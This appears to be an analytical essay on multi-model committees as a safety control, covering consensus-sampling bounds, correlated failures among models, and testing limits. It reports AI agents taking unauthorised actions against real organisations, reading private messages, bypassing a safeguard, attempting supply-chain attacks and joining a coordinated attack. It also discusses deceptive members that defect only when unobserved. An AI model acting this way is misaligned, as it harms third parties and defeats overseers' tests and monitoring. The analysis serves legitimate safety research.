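A committee that often abstains is of limited use. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant that always answers. It makes the same R tries but stores each rejected output with its acceptance probability. If every try fails, a "trace phase" takes the stored outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the N − s highest probabilities that members gave to that output, then returns the output with the largest sum.

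The version of *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) from December 2025 bounds the risk by

R × (average risk of the safe members) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that the trace phase returns a harmful output. The proof calls the last term negligible because Z is above zero and R can grow. This holds for a fixed committee if R is much larger than 1/Z. If Z is one in a million and R is 65, however, (1 − Z)^R is still more than 99.99%.

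The theorem then replaces R in the first term with N, which requires R to be no larger than N. A committee of three can therefore make at most three tries, and for Z = 0.1 it enters the trace phase 73% of the time. Reducing this to less than one in a million would take 132 tries, and so at least 132 members.

Adding members may not help, because it can also lower Z. Suppose the safe members have the smallest possible majority, s = (N + 1)/2, the value Cui and colleagues use in their experiments when N is odd. If the unsafe members give zero probability to everything the safe members might say, Z is at most 1/s, even if all safe members are identical. With at most N tries, the committee then enters the trace phase at least 12.5% of the time, whatever its size. The condition on R therefore keeps the extra term from becoming negligible in this case.

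The resulting harm can be substantial. In a committee of three, suppose two identical safe members choose among many harmless programs and a deceptive member always writes X. With s = 2 and R = 3, all three tries fail 12.5% of the time. Each rejected output is X with probability 2/3. If at least two of the three rejected outputs are harmless, the trace phase compares only harmless ones. Otherwise X enters the comparison and wins, because the deceptive member gives it probability 1. X wins in 20/27 of the cases where all three tries fail, so the committee outputs X about 9.3% of the time, when consensus sampling would have abstained. The theorem allows only a negligible risk here, since the safe members never write X.

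If the safe members have no overlap, every output's acceptance probability is zero. If the trace phase breaks ties in favour of the earliest outputs, it returns X whenever X is one of the first two, which happens 5/9 of the time. Picking a member at random would produce X only 1/3 of the time.

Allowing R to exceed N restores a valid bound, with R instead of N in the first term. In the example with identical safe members, raising R to 20 cuts the chance of reaching the trace phase to about one in a million, but consensus sampling would then abstain just as rarely. The variant makes a difference only when the original would abstain, and in those cases the main guarantee doesn't cover the variant's answer.

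Cui and colleagues report much better results for their variant in simulations, which they repeated 8,000 times. They based the safe members' probabilities on outputs from three Qwen models on two sets of harmful prompts and altered these probabilities to create unsafe members. Their "safe rate" is the share of all runs in which a safe member produced the final response. Subtracting the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share from unsafe members:

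| Condition | Original: safe members | Original: abstained | Original: unsafe members | Variant: safe members | Variant: unsafe members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe members collude | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The variant gives far more responses from safe members, but it also gives more from unsafe ones in every condition. If abstaining is harmless, the original is safer by this measure. If users would turn to an unprotected model whenever the committee abstained, the variant might be preferable, because a larger share of its responses comes from safe members. These figures do not measure harm directly, because an unsafe member can produce a harmless response.

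### How the guarantee differs from regret

Regret compares the committee with a single member over the whole sequence, while the consensus sampling guarantee compares it with the safest s members on each prompt. Suppose three members each cause harm on a different third of a million prompts and have a one-in-a-million risk of harm on each of the rest. The best single member causes about 333,000 harms, so a committee with zero regret could cause just as many. But on each prompt, the other two members have only the one-in-a-million risk, so consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 20 causes at most 20 harms on average.

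Regret bounds give better limits when errors are common. If the best of three members errs on 1% of a million prompts, the small-loss bound for Hedge allows about 10,150 expected mistakes. If all three members have a 1% risk on every prompt, consensus sampling with R = 20 guarantees only that the expected number is at most 200,000. The regret bound adds a relatively small number to the best member's mistakes, whereas the consensus sampling bound multiplies the risk of the safest members.

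Multiplication is better for extremely rare harms. If the safe members' risk is zero, R times that risk is also zero, while the Hedge bound for three members still allows ln 3, or about 1.1, expected mistakes. Vyas and colleagues prove bounds of both kinds for copyright. Suppose a model trained without a certain text would reproduce it by chance with probability 2^(−300). If the combined model is at most 2^20 times as likely as that model to give any particular output, the combined model's chance of reproducing the text is at most 2^(−280). If the limit applies only to typical outputs, the bound adds a term δ for the exceptions. A δ of 0.1% would allow the combined model to reproduce the text once in 1,000 responses, however unlikely that was by chance.

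Consensus sampling also needs no feedback. A weighted committee has to find out which answers were wrong, which may be impossible if the harm is a hidden message. Consensus sampling keeps no records, so a deceptive member gains no influence by behaving well for 1,000 rounds. But if operators catch a member defecting, it keeps its full influence until they remove it.

Cui and colleagues add feedback in a further version of their variant. When someone later judges a response to be unsafe, the committee excludes from similar tasks the member that gave that response the highest probability. In their simulations, this correctly identified unsafe members about 90% of the time. One mistake can leave a small committee without a safe majority. If a committee of three has one unsafe member and wrongly excludes a safe one, only one of the two remaining members is safe.

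## Do real models fail rarely and independently?

The regret and mistake bounds hold even if all members fail on the same inputs, so they guarantee little more than the best member's record. A committee can do far better than its best member if its members fail on different inputs. The coverage condition for consensus sampling is a weaker form of this assumption.

Suppose a committee follows the majority of five members, each of which fails on 1% of inputs. If they fail independently, the probability that three or more fail together is

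10·p³(1 − p)² + 5·p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p = 0.01, this is about one input in 100,000, so the vote is a thousand times more reliable than a single member.

Now suppose that one input in 1,000 has some feature that makes all five members fail, such as a misleading comment in the code. Each member still fails on 1% of inputs overall, and nine tenths of its failures are independent of the others'. But the committee now fails on about one input in 1,000, a hundred times as often as before. Adding members doesn't help, because the shared cause keeps the rate at one in 1,000 even with eleven members, who would fail as a committee on only about one input in two billion if their failures were independent.

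Testing each member separately would not reveal the problem, because each member's error rate is the same in both cases. The correlation between any two members' failures is also only about 0.1, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together.

Members can fail together even without a common flaw, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and each member fails on a hard input with probability 10% and never fails on an easy one. The average failure rate is again 1%, and on any given input the members fail independently. Yet the majority is wrong on 0.86% of the hard inputs, or about one input in 1,170 overall. In general, if θ is the chance that a member fails on a particular input, the probability that two members fail together is the average of θ². This exceeds the square of the average of θ by the variance of θ, so any variation in difficulty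 produces correlated failures.

### The same experiment in 1986 and 2026

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In multi-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each version ran on a million random inputs.

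Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

The shared faults involved students from both universities. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked only one of these two cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing may be better at removing faults found in only one program than shared faults, which would make shared faults a larger proportion of those that remain. They limit their conclusion to this application and don't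 claim that voting is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. Of 69 configurations drawn from five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, 48 produced a program that passed an initial screen of 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

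Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible committee of three programs, and the committees failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no committee failed more than 419 times. In each of the three languages, exactly 419 inputs caused two or more programs to fail. Voting therefore removed the errors of an unusually bad program but not the errors that many programs shared. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

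Voting looked less effective in a broader test. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs raised the average share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. For committees of three the figure was 43%, and it fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Mixing models helped much more than mixing programming languages or prompts.

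### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, such pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

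A committee of models from different companies may be less varied than it looks. Two models in the study, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

These figures measure how similar the models' wrong answers are, not how often the models are wrong at the same time. Under the query rule, two members that err on the same question still trigger a query if their answers differ. If the only possible answers are "safe" and "unsafe", two wrong members always agree, so the relevant figure is how often they err together.

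Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers both kinds of similarity. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong answer 0.33% of the time, for a chance agreement of 81.3%. If the two models actually agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is 8.7/18.7, or about 0.46. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their final answers.

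Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on the hardest questions than on the others, so differences in difficulty probably don't explain the trend.

Errors in the answer key could explain part of this pattern. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer counts as making the same mistake, and better models will do this more often. Both studies also rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, where many models can pick the same plausible wrong option. The studies give good reason to doubt that models fail independently, but they don't provide a correlation estimate that designers could use for a committee that reviews code.

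### From pairs of models to whole committees

When a committee averages numerical estimates, the correlation between pairs is enough to calculate how much extra members help. Suppose N members have unbiased errors with the same variance and a correlation of ρ between any two. The variance of their average error is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times that of one member, so the committee is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

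independent members. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives such a ceiling for panels of language models that judge other models' answers.

Correlated errors can severely limit the benefit of adding models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 estimates are worth 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models could never raise this above 1.69. Asking one model the same question repeatedly helps even less. On four data sets, 30 answers from a typical model were worth between 1.08 and 1.31 independent ones.

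For right-or-wrong answers, pairwise correlations are not enough. Suppose three members are each wrong half the time. The table shows two such committees, each with four equally likely patterns of failure:

| Members that are wrong, each pattern with probability 1/4 | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| A only, B only, C only, or all three | 25% |
| None, A and B, A and C, or B and C | 75% |

In both committees, any two members are wrong together exactly a quarter of the time, so their pairwise correlations are zero. But the majority vote is wrong three times as often in one committee as in the other.

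In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a preprint from the company Kaikaku, Chen (2026) measured how often 67 models all failed on the same problem. All of them, including recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval for the observed rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few grading errors would noticeably change the result.

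How much joint failure matters depends on the committee's rule. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A committee that asked for help at every disagreement would therefore have erred on at most 1.6% of questions, the share that every model got wrong. But it would have needed help on at least 14.1%, because the majority was wrong on that many questions while some model was right.

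### How often do models misbehave on purpose?

Accidental errors on exam questions are weak evidence about defections. Two copies of a deceptive model might detect the same opportunity to defect and both act on it, even if their accidental errors were independent. Measured rates of misbehaviour also depend heavily on the test.

In July 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs (about 8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The 8% figure is not a rate for ordinary use, because the task was a hacking exercise and Sol ran without the classifiers that normally prevent misuse. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during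 cyber testing* reports that neither model was commercially available in the configuration tested.

Rates were much lower in simulated office work. OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. The flagged cases included using a service's credentials to read private messages and bypassing a safeguard on a live system. Astra was flagged about once per 1,600 tasks, or about 630 times per million, so an error budget of zero would be unrealistic.

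Socket points out that Astra's better behaviour in the tested settings does not show that it will stay within its authorised scope everywhere. In a separate UK AISI evaluation, Astra attempted supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other programs depend on) against simulated open-source maintainers. OpenAI also acknowledges that evaluation awareness, the tendency of models to recognise that they are being tested, limits its results.

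None of these counts separates a deceptive member that waits for an opportunity from a model that oversteps its instructions to finish a task. Either kind of misbehaviour endangers a committee if several members do it together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that had found a shared message board joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The agents were in contact and were a small part of the tens of thousands launched, so the figure is not a general defection rate, but it suggests that agents from one developer are not independent members.

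### What a clean test record can rule out

Suppose a member fails with probability p on each test, independently of the others. It passes n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million rounds.

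The rule also applies when a study finds no misbehaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no confirmed sabotage by four frontier models acting as coding assistants on AI safety research, although Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part. Refusals weaken such evidence. If a model refused half of 1,000 tasks and completed the rest honestly, the limit on its sabotage rate on accepted tasks would be 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

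A member that defects at random once in a million rounds has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests. Ruling out a higher rate would take about three million tests without a defection. At one minute per answer, a reviewer would need 50,000 hours to check them.

Multiplying the members' measured failure rates takes fewer tests than measuring the committee's rate directly, but it is valid only if the members fail independently. In the example with five members, a few thousand tests are enough to estimate a 1% error rate for each member, and independence then implies that the majority fails on about one in 100,000 inputs. But a shared cause of failure present in one in 50,000 inputs would triple the committee's failure rate, and 10,000 tests would miss it 82% of the time. Confirming the committee's rate directly would take about 300,000 tests without a committee failure. Butler and Finelli's *The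 Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* likewise concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

Even three million tests would be of little use against a member that defects only when it believes nobody is checking. Suppose it would defect in a fraction d of real rounds, but mistakes a test for a real round only with probability q. Its failure rate in tests is then qd, and the rule of three gives

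d ≤ 3/(nq)

If the member is fooled by one test in 1,000, then 10,000 clean tests show only that it would defect in at most 30% of real rounds. If no test ever fools it, a clean record puts no limit on d.
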